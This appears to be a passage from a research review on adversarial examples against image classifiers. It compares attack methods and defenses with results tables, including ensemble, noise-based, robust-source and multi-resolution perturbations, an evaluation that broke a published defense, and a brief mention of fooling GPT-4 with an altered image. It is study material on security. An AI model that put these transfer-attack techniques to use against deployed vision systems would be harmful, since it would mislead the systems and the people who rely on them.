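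This shows that a perturbation doesn't need a large ensemble to be recognizable to unseen classifiers, but it isn't independent evidence that recognizable content causes transfer. If a pattern shown alone can make a network predict "viaduct", it isn't surprising that a weaker version added to a photograph can too. The test also relied on classifiers, which may recognize patterns that mean nothing to people.

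Zhao, Chu and colleagues (2022), in *Minimizing Maximum Model Discrepancy for Transferable Black-box Targeted Attacks*, explain targeted transfer without referring to visible content at all. They derive this bound:

$$E(h_b) \le \hat{E}(h_s) + \sup_{h,\,h'} \hat{D}(h, h') + \Omega$$

The attack's error on the unseen network $h_b$ is at most the sum of three terms: its error on the source network $h_s$, the largest disagreement on the attacked images between any two networks that classify ordinary photographs well, and a minor remainder $\Omega$. An attack should therefore transfer well if it works on the source network and other networks that classify ordinary photographs well respond to it the same way.

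To reduce disagreement, Zhao and colleagues trained a generator against two source networks. They kept adjusting the networks to disagree as much as possible about the attacked images while still classifying ordinary photographs correctly. The generator had to make both give the target label anyway. A clear picture of the target could do this, but the bound would hold equally well for an invisible pattern that all the networks had learned.

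### Target features and transfer

More recently, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2025) propose in *Rethinking Target Label Conditioning in Adversarial Attacks* that transfer depends on how complete the target's features are and how many of them the perturbation contains. Different networks rely on different parts of an object, so a missing detail could make the attack fail on some networks.

They support this with two demonstrations on ResNet-152. Covering the buttons in a photograph of a trench coat changed the label to "lab coat", and adding more sea lion features to an image raised the probability of "sea lion". These examples illustrate the idea, but two are too few to establish how general it is.

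The paper's own attack, 2D-TGAF, uses part of an image generator, Stable Diffusion 2, to turn the target's name into a rough spatial layout. This is meant to preserve details such as a barometer's pointer. During training, the method blanks out random blocks of the perturbation, so the remaining parts must contain enough of the target to work without them.

The table compares 2D-TGAF with four other attacks at a budget of 16/255, with results averaged over eight target classes. CGNC is a generator that receives the target's name through CLIP, an image-and-text model. SU is a gradient-based attack that perturbs the whole image and a random crop together so that both gain similar target features.

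| Attack | Success on Inception-v3 (source) | Average on six unseen networks | Success on ResNet-152 (source) | Average on six unseen networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM with momentum | 99.9% | 0.5% | 99.7% | 0.4% |
| SU | 99.6% | 4.3% | 95.1% | 12.8% |
| Generator of Yang, Dong and colleagues | 93.4% | 51.1% | 93.2% | 47.0% |
| CGNC | 96.0% | 52.8% | 95.9% | 58.4% |
| 2D-TGAF | 98.2% | 68.9% | 97.8% | 64.3% |

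The figures for BIM with momentum and the 2021 generator match those that Yang, Dong and colleagues published for DenseNet-201, while Liu, Peng and colleagues list DenseNet-121. One of the six test networks may therefore differ between rows, but this could not explain gaps of 40 points or more.

On the source networks, BIM with momentum was slightly stronger than any of the generators. On unseen networks, it almost never produced the target label, while the generators did so about half the time or more. The generators' perturbations contain visible features of the target class, so such features are compatible with strong targeted transfer. The generators' slightly weaker results on the source networks would be expected if their perturbations contained fewer patterns that only the source network responds to.

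The evidence that more complete features improve transfer is weaker. With ResNet-152 as the source network, 2D-TGAF's average success on unseen networks fell from 64.3% to 60.0% without the random blanking, and to 59.9% when CGNC's way of representing the target replaced the spatial layout. Both parts help, but Liu, Peng and colleagues judged how complete the features were from pictures and did not measure it. The two parts might help for other reasons, such as reducing overfitting to the source network.

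Gradient-based attacks provide some support for the idea that more target features help. Everywhere Attack was the best targeted attack of its kind in tests by Wang and colleagues. It divides the image into small regions and attacks all of them, so some evidence for the target is likely to appear wherever an unseen network is most sensitive.

Jiang, McDonagh and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack*, came closer to an experiment on visible content by varying it deliberately. They generated whole new images instead of using small perturbations. Each image had a main subject, such as a particular dog, and a secondary object in the background, which they call a carrier. The carrier was either a different object that looked moderately similar to the target, a different object with additional target features, or the target itself. They then altered each image to make ResNet-50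 give the target label.

In the main series, the attack succeeded on ResNet-50, the source network, for 96.5% to 98.3% of images, whatever the carrier. On unseen networks, the target appeared among the top five labels for 2.17% of images without a carrier, 7.23% with a moderately similar carrier, 15.17% with one that had additional target features, and 34.23% when the carrier was the target itself. Since success on ResNet-50 barely changed, the difference in transfer probably came from the content of the images.

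The highest figure is the least informative, because a network that includes "zebra" among its top five labels is partly right if there is a zebra in the background. Carriers that contain only features of the target avoid this problem, but those features made almost no difference in two other versions of the method. Jiang and colleagues note that those versions did not consistently draw the requested features.

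They also asked people to choose the main subject of each image from four labels, including the target. The majority chose the intended subject for 5,398 of 5,400 images. This rules out the target having become the main subject, but people may well have noticed it in the background. When the researchers painted over the carrier (the visible object) in 1,130 successful attacks from the main series, 52.8% no longer produced the target label. In the rest, the remaining changes to the image were enough to produce it.

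## Noise and spatial structure with a single model

Using an ensemble makes perturbations recognizable by removing what is peculiar to each network, but attacking hundreds of networks takes a lot of computation. Researchers have also tried to get recognizable perturbations from a single network by averaging over noisy copies of the image or by restricting the patterns a perturbation can contain. The results depend heavily on how the network was trained and which patterns are allowed.

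### Averaging gradients blurs the classifier

When SmoothGrad averages the gradient of a class score $f$ over $n$ noisy copies of an image, the result estimates the gradient of a different function, a blurred version of the score. If $N$ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, then

$$\hat{f}_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(x+N)\right], \qquad \nabla \hat{f}_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla f(x+N)\right] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\nabla f(x+N_j)$$

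The blurred score at an image is an average of the original scores at surrounding images, weighted toward the nearest. The middle equation holds because the slope of an average is the average of the slopes.

To see why this helps, suppose an image has a single pixel $x$ and its score is $x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$. The ripple never changes the score by more than 0.01, but the slope varies between −9 and 11, so the gradient at any one point is almost useless for estimating the overall trend. Blurring the score with a standard deviation of just 0.01 removes almost all of the ripple and leaves a slope of 1.

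However, the blurred gradient describes the blurred classifier, not the network. An attacker who follows it doesn't exploit the network's small-scale ripples, as an ordinary white-box attack can. Averaging also leaves some noise, which *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes partly to noisy copies whose pixel values fall outside the valid range. Smilkov and colleagues found that SmoothGrad helped most when the object stood against a uniform background, and acknowledged that the sharper maps might have another cause, such as noise affecting some textures more than others.

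### Checkerboards from an ordinary network

Menn and colleagues added up one network's perturbations over 1,000 noisy copies of a photograph. At a noise level of 0.05, the sum showed faint checkerboard patterns. When they raised the noise to 0.6, more than half the range from black to white, the checkerboards became more obvious and their spacing changed.

They suspected a known side effect of how convolutional networks process images. Many layers move a filter across the image in steps of more than one pixel. If a filter three pixels wide moves two pixels at a time, its positions overlap at every other pixel. During backpropagation, those pixels receive gradient from two filter positions and the others from only one, which can produce a regular grid. The grid depends on the network's design and appears in the same place for every copy, so adding copies makes it clearer. Networks with different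 designs should have different grids, which would partly cancel in an average over many models.

The noise level of 0.6 is also a problem because an ordinary network has never learned to classify such noisy images. When Menn and colleagues gave ResNet-50 pure noise, it classified it as "window screen" 78.8% of the time. Blurring a classifier averages its scores over noisy images, so with enough noise the average carries little information about the object in the photograph.

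Menn and colleagues averaged finished perturbations rather than the gradients at each step of one attack, so the result isn't exactly an attack on the blurred network. Without accuracy figures, the trial shows only that using many noisy copies doesn't guarantee a recognizable object.

### What training with noise changes

Perturbations from a single network can look like the target class if the network has trained on noisy images. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, studied a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet photographs with added Gaussian noise. They then applied randomized smoothing with noise of standard deviation 0.5. This defense runs the network on many noisy copies of each image and averages the answers.

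Randomized smoothing comes with a mathematical guarantee. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the averaged probabilities of the two most likely labels, no perturbation can change the answer if its L2 norm is at most

$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_1) - \Phi^{-1}(p_2)\right)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the guaranteed radius is 0.64. Spread evenly over a 224-by-224-pixel color image, a change that large is less than half a brightness step per value.

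Kaur and colleagues attacked this classifier with 300 steps of PGD, averaging the gradient over 20 noisy copies of the image at each step. The attack raised the average raw score of a chosen class and could change the image by an L2 norm of up to 40. The altered photographs visibly took on features of the target class. An attack with the same budget on an ordinary network only made the photograph grainier, so a large budget alone doesn't explain the features.

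With noise at a standard deviation of 1, the attack tended to produce a single coherent object, while at 0.25 it scattered pieces of the target around the image. The number of noisy copies mattered much less. Images made with one copy per step looked slightly less developed, including a terrier with fewer ears, but using more than 20 copies made little difference. Even one copy per step uses 300 different noise samples over the whole attack, so these results don't show that averaging is unnecessary.

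Training with noise probably matters because it makes faint patterns useless to the network. Gaussian noise contains a random amount of every pattern, and at a standard deviation of 0.5 that amount typically has an L2 norm of about 0.5. The average DeepFool perturbation on GoogLeNet would have a norm of about 0.4 for a mid-gray image. Noise would often obscure patterns that faint, so a network trained with it has to rely on larger ones, such as shapes and broad areas of color, which people can see too.

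Smilkov and colleagues had already found that training with noise sharpened gradient maps even without SmoothGrad, and that combining the two gave the clearest maps. This suggests that training with noise explains much of the difference between the checkerboards and the terriers. But the experiments don't isolate its effect, because Menn and colleagues used much smaller perturbations than Kaur and colleagues, who also didn't show results for a blurred network trained without noise.

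The budget also makes it hard to compare strength. An L2 norm of 40, equivalent to changing every value by 26 brightness steps, is about five times that of the perturbations in the many-model experiments. Kaur and colleagues judged the images by eye and did not measure how often smaller perturbations succeeded or whether any of them transferred.

### Procedural noise

An attacker can also give a perturbation visible structure without using the network's gradient at all. Co, de Maupeou and Muñoz-González (2018), in *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks*, borrowed Perlin noise, which film studios use to draw natural-looking textures. It assigns random directions to the points of a grid and blends smoothly between them. Co and colleagues added up several layers of this noise at finer and finer scales to get a value $S(x,y)$ at each pixel,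 then passed it through a sine wave:

$$G(x,y) = \sin\left(2\pi\phi\, S(x,y)\right)$$

The sine turns gentle slopes into sharp, winding bands. Only four numbers control the pattern: the horizontal and vertical wavelengths, the number of layers, and the frequency $\phi$. An ordinary attack can set more than 100,000 pixel values independently.

The researchers generated 1,000 random Perlin patterns and added each one to 5,000 ImageNet photographs, with a limit of 16 brightness steps. Inception v3 misclassified 22.3% of the original photographs. Its median error rate was 27.0% with random static of the same size and 57.7% with Perlin noise. A single pattern caused errors on 86.7% of photographs for VGG-19, 77.4% for ResNet-50 and 73.2% for Inception v3, although the researchers had not computed it from any of these models.

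To measure how much the restriction weakens the Perlin attack, Co and colleagues compared it with the bandit attack, which can change the whole image. Both attacks use only the probabilities that Inception v3 returns for each submitted image. The Perlin attack uses these probabilities to choose better values for its four parameters. Success rates exclude photographs that the network misclassified before the attack.

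| Attack | Query limit per image | Average queries when successful | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perlin noise | 100 | 7.0 | 91.6% |
| Perlin noise | 1,000 | 8.4 | 92.8% |
| Bandit attack | 100 | 29.0 | 36.7% |
| Bandit attack | 1,000 | 224 | 73.6% |
| Bandit attack | 10,000 | 888 | 96.9% |

The restriction made the search much faster but lowered the highest success rate the attack could reach. Raising the search limit tenfold increased the Perlin attack's success rate by only 1.2 points, probably because no setting of the four numbers fools the network on the remaining photographs.

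Perlin patterns have obvious structure but don't depict the object in the photograph, and most don't seem to work by depicting another class either. Some pushed networks toward labels with a similar texture, such as "brain coral" and "maze". But for about 80% of the patterns, no label appeared on more than 10% of the photographs. Co and colleagues suggest that the bands overstimulate the simple edge and texture detectors in a network's early layers, which networks trained on the same photographs tend to share. Perturbations can therefore transfer well without showing a recognizable object.

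### Perturbations confined to a few regions

A different restriction controls where a perturbation falls. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Structured Adversarial Attack*, divided each image into small blocks, 13 by 13 pixels on ImageNet, and added a penalty to the Carlini-Wagner attack:

$$\min_{\delta}\; f(x+\delta) + \gamma\,\|\delta\|_2^2 + \tau \sum_{g} \|\delta_g\|_2$$

Here $f$ falls as the target label's score rises relative to the others, and $\delta_g$ is the part of the perturbation in block $g$. The last term makes the perturbation group-sparse, meaning that it leaves whole blocks unchanged. The squared penalty in the middle becomes negligible for small changes, so on its own it lets the attack alter every block slightly. The last term instead grows in proportion to the size of the change in each block, so if changing a block reduces $f$ too little to offset this penalty, $\delta_g$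 becomes exactly zero.

Both versions produced the target label on all the ImageNet images, so the cost shows up in the size of the perturbations. For targets of average difficulty, the figures were:

| Attack | Values changed | L2 norm | L∞ norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 263,140 | 0.68 | 0.030 |
| Group-sparse | 52,328 | 1.06 | 0.075 |

The group-sparse attack changed about a fifth of the values in the image, but its L2 norm was 56% larger and its largest change was 2.5 times as large. On CIFAR-10, the L2 norms were almost equal.

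The many tiny changes in an ordinary perturbation contribute to its effect. When Xu and colleagues kept only the largest changes in the Carlini-Wagner perturbations, to match the number of pixels altered by the group-sparse ones, just 6.7% still worked. An attack meant to alter few pixels therefore has to concentrate the perturbation from the start rather than trim it afterward.

The group-sparse perturbations also transferred slightly better from Inception v3 to most of the six other networks. The largest gain was on DenseNet-121, where the target appeared among the top five labels for 26% of images, compared with 15% for Carlini-Wagner. The larger size of the group-sparse perturbations could explain some of the improvement.

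Xu and colleagues call the perturbations more interpretable, but they measured only how much each one overlapped the image regions that most influenced the network's original answer. The overlap score was 0.77 for the group-sparse attack and 0.65 for Carlini-Wagner. In a few examples, the perturbation's shape also suggested the target class. When an attack changed the network's answer from "ostrich" to "unicycle", the perturbation was concentrated on an area resembling a unicycle's frame. The researchers did not test whether people could name the target from the perturbation.

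### Perturbations from an image generator

Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, restricted perturbations to what an image generator can draw. They adjusted the activity inside BigGAN, a network that produces realistic pictures, instead of adjusting pixels directly. In their most successful version, the generator's output became a square patch covering one-sixteenth of a photograph. The pixels under the patch could change by any amount, so people could easily see it.

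The patch had to make ResNet-50 give a chosen target label to any photograph, wherever the patch was placed in the image. Extra terms in the loss pushed the patch to look realistic and to resemble some class other than the target. The researchers measured strength as the network's average confidence in the target over 100 photographs. For each method, they kept making patches until they had 250 that ResNet-50 did not label as the target when given the patch alone.

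Patches optimized directly as pixels were the least effective of the seven methods compared, so using the generator made patches stronger. The best possible pixel patch can't be weaker than the best generated one, so the generator probably just made good patches easier to find. The patches also had to work across many photographs and positions, which favors large features over fine detail. Casper and colleagues report, however, that attacks with several aims at once generally succeeded less often and took longer to make.

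They also tried ordinary photographs of the target class as patches, but the network's average confidence in the target was only 0.0024. People could presumably recognize many of these objects, so a small picture of the target is evidently not enough to fool the network. A strong patch must contain something that the network responds to more than to a real example.

Casper and colleagues then tested whether the visible features of their patches or a hidden pattern caused the errors. Patches that made the network classify bees as flies contained colored circles. A traffic light also has colored circles, so the researchers pasted a photograph of one beside a bee. The network's classification changed from "bee" with 55% confidence to "fly" with 97% confidence.

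Nobody had optimized the traffic light's pixels against the network, so this is unusually direct evidence that a feature people can describe contributes to an error. But the evidence is limited, because the researchers tried up to ten natural objects for most of these attacks and displayed the six most affected photographs out of 50. The features are also large and plainly visible, so the result may not apply to perturbations of a few brightness steps.

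### Adding up many resolutions

In these three methods, the attacker either can't use most patterns or pays a penalty for spreading out. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, leave every pattern available but change how the attack searches. They write the perturbation as a sum of images at different resolutions, each enlarged to the full size $R$:

$$P = \sum_{r} \mathrm{rescale}_R(P_r)$$

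The smallest image, $P_1$, is a single color, and the largest, $P_{224}$, has a separate value for every pixel. The attack adjusts all the images at once. It could make the whole perturbation with $P_{224}$ alone, but in practice it uses the smaller images too.

This happens because one pixel of a 14-by-14 image covers a block of 256 pixels at full size, so its gradient is roughly the sum of theirs. Suppose each of those 256 gradients has a shared component of 0.1 and independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. At a single full-size pixel, the noise is ten times the shared component. In the sum, the shared component grows to 25.6 while the noise grows only to 16, so the coarse pixel mostly follows the shared component. This is another form of averaging, over neighboring pixels instead of networks or noisy copies.

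Broad changes also build up faster than fine ones, because almost every image in the sum can represent a broad patch of color, while only the largest few can represent fine speckle.

Photographs have a similar balance. If an image is split into waves of different frequencies, the power at frequency $f$ falls roughly as $1/f^2$, so broad variations dominate. Static, or white noise, has equal power at every frequency. Fort and Lakshminarayanan report that their perturbations follow the pattern of natural images, although in one caption they describe the spectrum as resembling white noise. Fort and Whitaker (2025) later used the same kind of sum in *Direct Ascent Synthesis* and also found a spectrum close to $1/f^2$.

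Random noise with a natural $1/f^2$ spectrum looks less like static and more like clouds, but it doesn't contain objects. The shapes of objects must come from the network's gradient.

To show what each step contributes, Fort and Lakshminarayanan used CLIP, the image-and-text model, to alter a blank image towards a description of the University of Cambridge. A plain full-resolution attack produced static. Adding noise to the pixels at each step gave a hint of structure, and also shifting the image randomly made buildings visible, even without the sum of resolutions. Adding that sum produced a clear picture.

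The paper's pictures from ordinary ImageNet classifiers came from seven networks attacked together, so they don't show what a single network can do. Fort and Whitaker provide better evidence about single models. They normally averaged gradients from three CLIP models, but found that one was sufficient and that using three improved the pictures only marginally. The choice of model still matters, because some CLIP models gave poor pictures for no obvious reason. Without the sum of resolutions, even three models with noise and shifts did not give a coherent image.

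These pictures start from a blank image, and the changes to it aren't limited to a small size, so they show more about what the models have learned than about how strong a subtle perturbation would be. Fort and Lakshminarayanan did use multi-resolution perturbations to fool commercial models such as GPT-4, in one case into mistaking a turtle for a cannon. These individual examples don't show whether the method beats an unconstrained attack of the same size.

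### Interpretable perturbations without robustness

Fort and Lakshminarayanan also used multiple resolutions as a defense. Their classifier receives noisy, shifted copies of an image at four resolutions. It combines predictions from several of its layers using a rule called CrossMax, which limits the influence of any one layer. Large perturbations against it made images look like the attack's target. One divided a pear into two apples, and another turned an elephant green and spiky to make it a dinosaur. They hypothesized that a model is robust if attacks on it typically look interpretable. With perturbations limited to 8/255, they reported accuracy under attack of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, without training on attacked images.

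Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found that most of this robustness came from attacks failing to find perturbations that existed. The defense's random changes and the CrossMax rule made its gradients a poor guide. Zhang and colleagues trained the defense with the published code, which gave somewhat lower accuracy on CIFAR-10 than the paper's largest ensemble, and strengthened the attack in stages:

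| Attack (budget 8/255) | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack, the standard test suite | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Computed with a plain average in place of CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients also averaged over the defense's randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps, more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

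Averaging gradients over the defense's randomness works for the same reason as SmoothGrad. The gradients fluctuate from one run to the next, but their average recovers the slope of the average score. Fort discovered a bug in an early version of the evaluation that had allowed perturbations up to ten times too large. The table gives the corrected figures, measured on 100 test images.

The corrected attack also produced some recognizable perturbations within the small budget. When Zhang and colleagues magnified the perturbations, a few clearly showed the target, including one that made a cat look like a dog, but they could not interpret others. ME-Net, an earlier defense, also had low robustness even though the perturbations against it were interpretable. A network can therefore be easy to fool even when the perturbations make sense to people.

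## Perturbations made on robustly trained models

Adversarial training, the leading defense against attacks, trains a network on perturbations designed to fool it. Like training with random noise, it can make perturbations made on a single network resemble their targets. It can also make the network a better source for transfer attacks, although the networks with the clearest gradients are not always the best sources.

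### Training on attacked images

Ordinary training lowers the loss on the original images. Adversarial training lowers it on the worst allowed version of each image:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le r} J(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

Here $r$ is the training budget, the size of the perturbations that the network learns to resist. For each batch of images, PGD searches for perturbations that raise the loss, and backpropagation then adjusts the weights to lower it. With seven attack steps, each adjustment takes about eight times as much computation as in standard training.

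Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, credit Tsipras and colleagues with first noticing that robust training makes input gradients look more meaningful. Santurkar and colleagues then used robust classifiers to generate simple images by following the gradient of a chosen class. Kaur and colleagues coined the term "perceptually aligned gradients" for gradients that an attacker can follow to make an image look to people like the target class. Other researchers also use the term for gradients that merely highlight the relevant parts of an image.

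In face recognition, *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) shows gradients from adversarially trained models that trace a face's eyes, nose, mouth and contours.

### Shorter gradients

Menn and colleagues explain the change by the length of the gradient. If the training budget is small, the loss is nearly linear within it. The worst perturbation then points along the input gradient and raises the loss by $r$ times the gradient's length:

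$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le r} J(x+\delta) \approx J(x) + r\,\|\nabla_x J(x)\|_2$$

Adversarial training therefore penalizes long gradients. Noise makes a gradient longer without helping the network classify photographs, so training tends to remove it.

The penalty also favors spreading weight over all the useful pixels. Suppose two pixels always have the same brightness $v$, and a linear classifier multiplies each by a weight and adds the results. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give a score of $v$, and so do weights of 0.5 and 0.5, so ordinary training doesn't favor either pair. But the first pair has a squared length of 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, and the second has 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50. An attacker with an L2 budget of $r$ can lower the score by $0.91r$ with the first pair but only $0.71r$ with the second.

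The strongest perturbation is proportional to the weights, so it falls mostly on one pixel with the uneven pair and changes both equally with the even pair. If one pixel belongs to a shark's fin and the other to its snout, the even weights produce a perturbation that shows both parts. Menn and colleagues compare this with the effect of averaging over 270 networks.

This account is an argument rather than an experimental result, and its claim about even weights depends on the norm. With an L∞ budget, the attacker can lower the score by $r$ times the sum of the weights' absolute values. That sum is 1 for both pairs of weights, so training would not favor either pair. It would still penalize noise in the weights on pixels that carry no information about the label.

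### Changes that leave the set of natural images

Srinivas and colleagues offer a more general explanation. They treat natural images as lying on a curved surface, or manifold, that fills only a thin part of the space of possible pixel values. Slightly turning a shark's fin moves an image along the manifold to another plausible photograph, while covering the shark in static moves the image off it. They argue that robust networks have meaningful gradients because these networks respond much less to changes off the manifold than to changes along it.

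To make this precise, they add a small amount of Gaussian noise $u$ to an image and separate out its off-manifold part, $u_{\text{off}}$. For a network's score $f$, they show that

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x))^2\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[(f(x+u)-f(x))^2\right]} \approx \frac{\|\nabla^{\text{off}} f(x)\|^2}{\|\nabla f(x)\|^2}$$

where $\nabla^{\text{off}} f$ is the off-manifold part of the gradient. If the network barely responds to off-manifold noise, the ratio is near zero and almost all of the gradient lies along the manifold. Following it then changes the image in ways that photographs naturally vary.

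In the two-pixel example, the pixels are always equal in ordinary images, so brightening both by the same amount keeps an image on the manifold, while brightening one and darkening the other moves it off. The weights (0.9, 0.1) are the sum of an on-manifold part, (0.5, 0.5), and an off-manifold part, (0.4, −0.4). The off-manifold part contributes 0.32 of the gradient's squared length of 0.82 but never affects the score of an ordinary image. Removing it leaves the even weights.

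A penalty on the whole gradient should therefore shrink the off-manifold part first. The network needs some of the on-manifold part to tell classes apart, but it can lose the off-manifold part without making more errors on ordinary images.

A gradient along the manifold could still change something irrelevant, such as the sky behind a bird. Srinivas and colleagues prove that the gradient of a theoretically optimal classifier affects only the parts of an image that carry information about the label, and they hypothesize that robust networks behave similarly. To test this, they added an irrelevant letter "A" to images of handwritten digits. A standard network was already less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger for a robust network.

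They also trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with increasing robustness. The standard networks responded more to off-manifold noise than to on-manifold noise. As robustness increased, the response to off-manifold noise fell while the response to on-manifold noise stayed about the same. Past a certain point, both responses fell and accuracy dropped steeply.

The researchers measured how meaningful the gradients were by comparing them with the direction in which an image generator would change the image to make it more like a real photograph. The similarity peaked at an intermediate level of robustness. This supports their theory, but a neural network, not people, scored the similarity, and the researchers do not prove that robust training must have this effect.

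### Slightly robust source networks

In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) tested how the source network's robustness affects targeted transfer. They chose 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one from each class, and made each class the target for one photograph. Their sources were ten ResNet-50 networks with training budgets from 0 (standard training) to 5.

They attacked each source with 300 steps of a BIM variant that used momentum, randomly resized and cropped the image, and blurred the gradient. The attack raised the target label's raw score within an L∞ budget of 16/255. The table shows how often other networks gave the target label.

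| Test network | Standard source | Training budget 0.1 | Training budget 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| Inception-v3 | 43.6% | 73.1% | 55.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 77.9% | 84.0% | 67.0% |
| Average of eight convolutional networks | 43.2% | 72.6% | 57.4% |
| ViT (transformer) | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP (transformer) | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

Perturbations fooled convolutional networks best when the source model was trained with a budget of about 0.1. Spread evenly over a 224-by-224-pixel color image, that budget is a fifteenth of a brightness step per value. At a budget of 1, the robust source's average advantage over the standard source was half as large, and it did worse than the standard source on DenseNet-121. Success fell further at higher budgets. The two transformers in the table were easier to fool with the more robust source.

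The best training budget also depends on the attack. When the attack used the ordinary training loss instead of the target's raw score, its average success on the eight convolutional networks was 13% with the standard source, 54% with a source trained at a budget of 0.1, and 61% with one trained at a budget of 1.

Springer and colleagues suggest that slightly robust networks share more features with other networks. To test this, they altered photographs until the source network's last layer before the output responded to each one almost as it did to a different photograph. They then checked whether other networks also responded similarly to the two images. On ViT, the cosine similarity between the responses was 0.07 when the source network had standard training, 0.21 when it was trained with a budget of 0.5, and 0.09 with a budget of 5. Across the test networks, similarity generally peaked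 at about the same training budgets as the success rate of targeted attacks.

They suspect that highly robust networks stop using many of the small patterns that standard networks rely on. These could include entangled features, such as the texture of a dog's nose. An attack on a highly robust network would then leave those patterns unchanged.

*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) reports no link between a source's robustness and transfer. The researchers ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 networks by robustness and tested ten, one from each tenth of the ranking. Correlations between robustness and transfer success ranged from −0.5 to 0.5. These results don't contradict the ImageNet results, because ten networks are too few to detect a moderate correlation, and the correlation could be near zero if transfer first rises and then falls as robustness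 increases. The defended networks may also all have been past the point where extra robustness helps transfer.

### Why the clearest perturbations need not be the strongest

Springer and colleagues took their robust ImageNet networks from the same public collection as Srinivas and colleagues. Srinivas and colleagues found that gradients looked steadily more natural as robustness increased. But Springer and colleagues found that perturbations transferred best to convolutional networks when they were made on networks trained with a very small perturbation budget. Neither experiment measured whether people could recognize the finished perturbations, but together they suggest that visible meaning can keep increasing after attack strength has started to fall.

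An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose a test network's score changes by 3 for each unit of a visible shape in the perturbation and by 4 for each unit of a fine texture. The score doesn't change with patterns specific to the source network. All the perturbations have an L2 norm of 1.

| Source | Shape | Texture | Quirks | Effect on test network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
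| Standard | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.93 | 1.8 |
| Slightly robust | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.53 | 4.2 |
| Highly robust | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 |

Perturbations made on a slightly robust model are clearer and stronger because many of the quirks are gone. More robustness also removes the texture, which makes them clearer still but weaker.

If the test network were also highly robust and responded only to the shape, the effects would be 0.6, 1.8 and 3.0, and the clearest perturbation would be the strongest. Springer and colleagues found this pattern when they attacked networks with a training budget of 3. Perturbations made on standard source networks did not transfer to them, but the success rate rose substantially as the source network became more robust.

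*Why Does Little Robustness Help?* explains the rise and fall through two properties of the source network. One is smoothness, meaning that the gradient changes little when the image changes slightly. The other is how closely the source's gradient matches the test network's. As the budget for adversarial training grows, smoothness improves quickly at first and then levels off, while the match between gradients keeps getting worse.

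In the same paper's experiments, some other kinds of training improved transfer more than adversarial training. In targeted attacks on four CIFAR-10 networks with a budget of 8/255, average success was 46% with a standard source model and 60% with an adversarially trained one. It was 68% when training penalized the input gradient directly, and 78% with sharpness-aware minimization, which looks for weights that still work well after small changes to them. These figures don't measure how recognizable the perturbations were, so we can't tell from them whether visible content contributed to the gains.

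### One robust network or many ordinary ones

An attacker needs to train a robust network only once and can then use it for any number of images. Springer and colleagues' attack takes 300 gradient computations per photograph, compared with 135,000 for averaged BIM over 270 networks. But an attacker can download standard networks and avoid training altogether. Adversarial training on ImageNet takes so much computation that Springer and colleagues relied on public robust networks, which limited them to ResNet-50 as a source.

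In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) trained 36 network designs using free adversarial training, with an L∞ training budget of 2/255. This method takes less computation than standard adversarial training. It repeats each batch of images several times and uses each backward pass to update both the weights and the perturbation.

They then made untargeted perturbations on four small designs, each in a standard and a robust version, with an attack budget of 16/255. The table shows the average accuracy of eight larger designs on 2,000 attacked photographs.

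| Source networks | Standard test networks | Robust test networks |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Robust | 26.6% | 13.2% |

Perturbations made on robust networks were much more effective than those made on standard networks when the target was also robust, but they lowered the accuracy of standard targets by only 6 more points. The robust source networks may have been trained with too large a perturbation budget for the best transfer. A change of 2/255 at every value has an L2 norm of about 3, while Springer and colleagues' best budget was 0.1. This comparison is inexact because the two budgets use different norms, which allow different perturbations.

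Awad and colleagues attribute the advantage to features that people would recognize. In their example, a robust DenseNet-121 relied on an ostrich's head, body and legs, while the standard version relied more on feather texture and patches of background. This fits the results, but it doesn't show that those features caused the perturbations to transfer.

For untargeted attacks on standard networks, a large ensemble is probably stronger. Averaged BIM perturbations from 270 networks lowered accuracy to 13.2% with about a third of the budget that Awad and colleagues used. However, Awad and colleagues used different photographs and different test networks, including a transformer.

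The ensemble also seems to work better for targeted attacks when the budget is small. Liu, Chen and colleagues' joint attack on 64 networks succeeded on 58% to 79% of images for two target classes, with a budget of 8/255. Perturbations made on the slightly robust ResNet-50 had an average success rate of 73% against convolutional networks, but with twice that budget.

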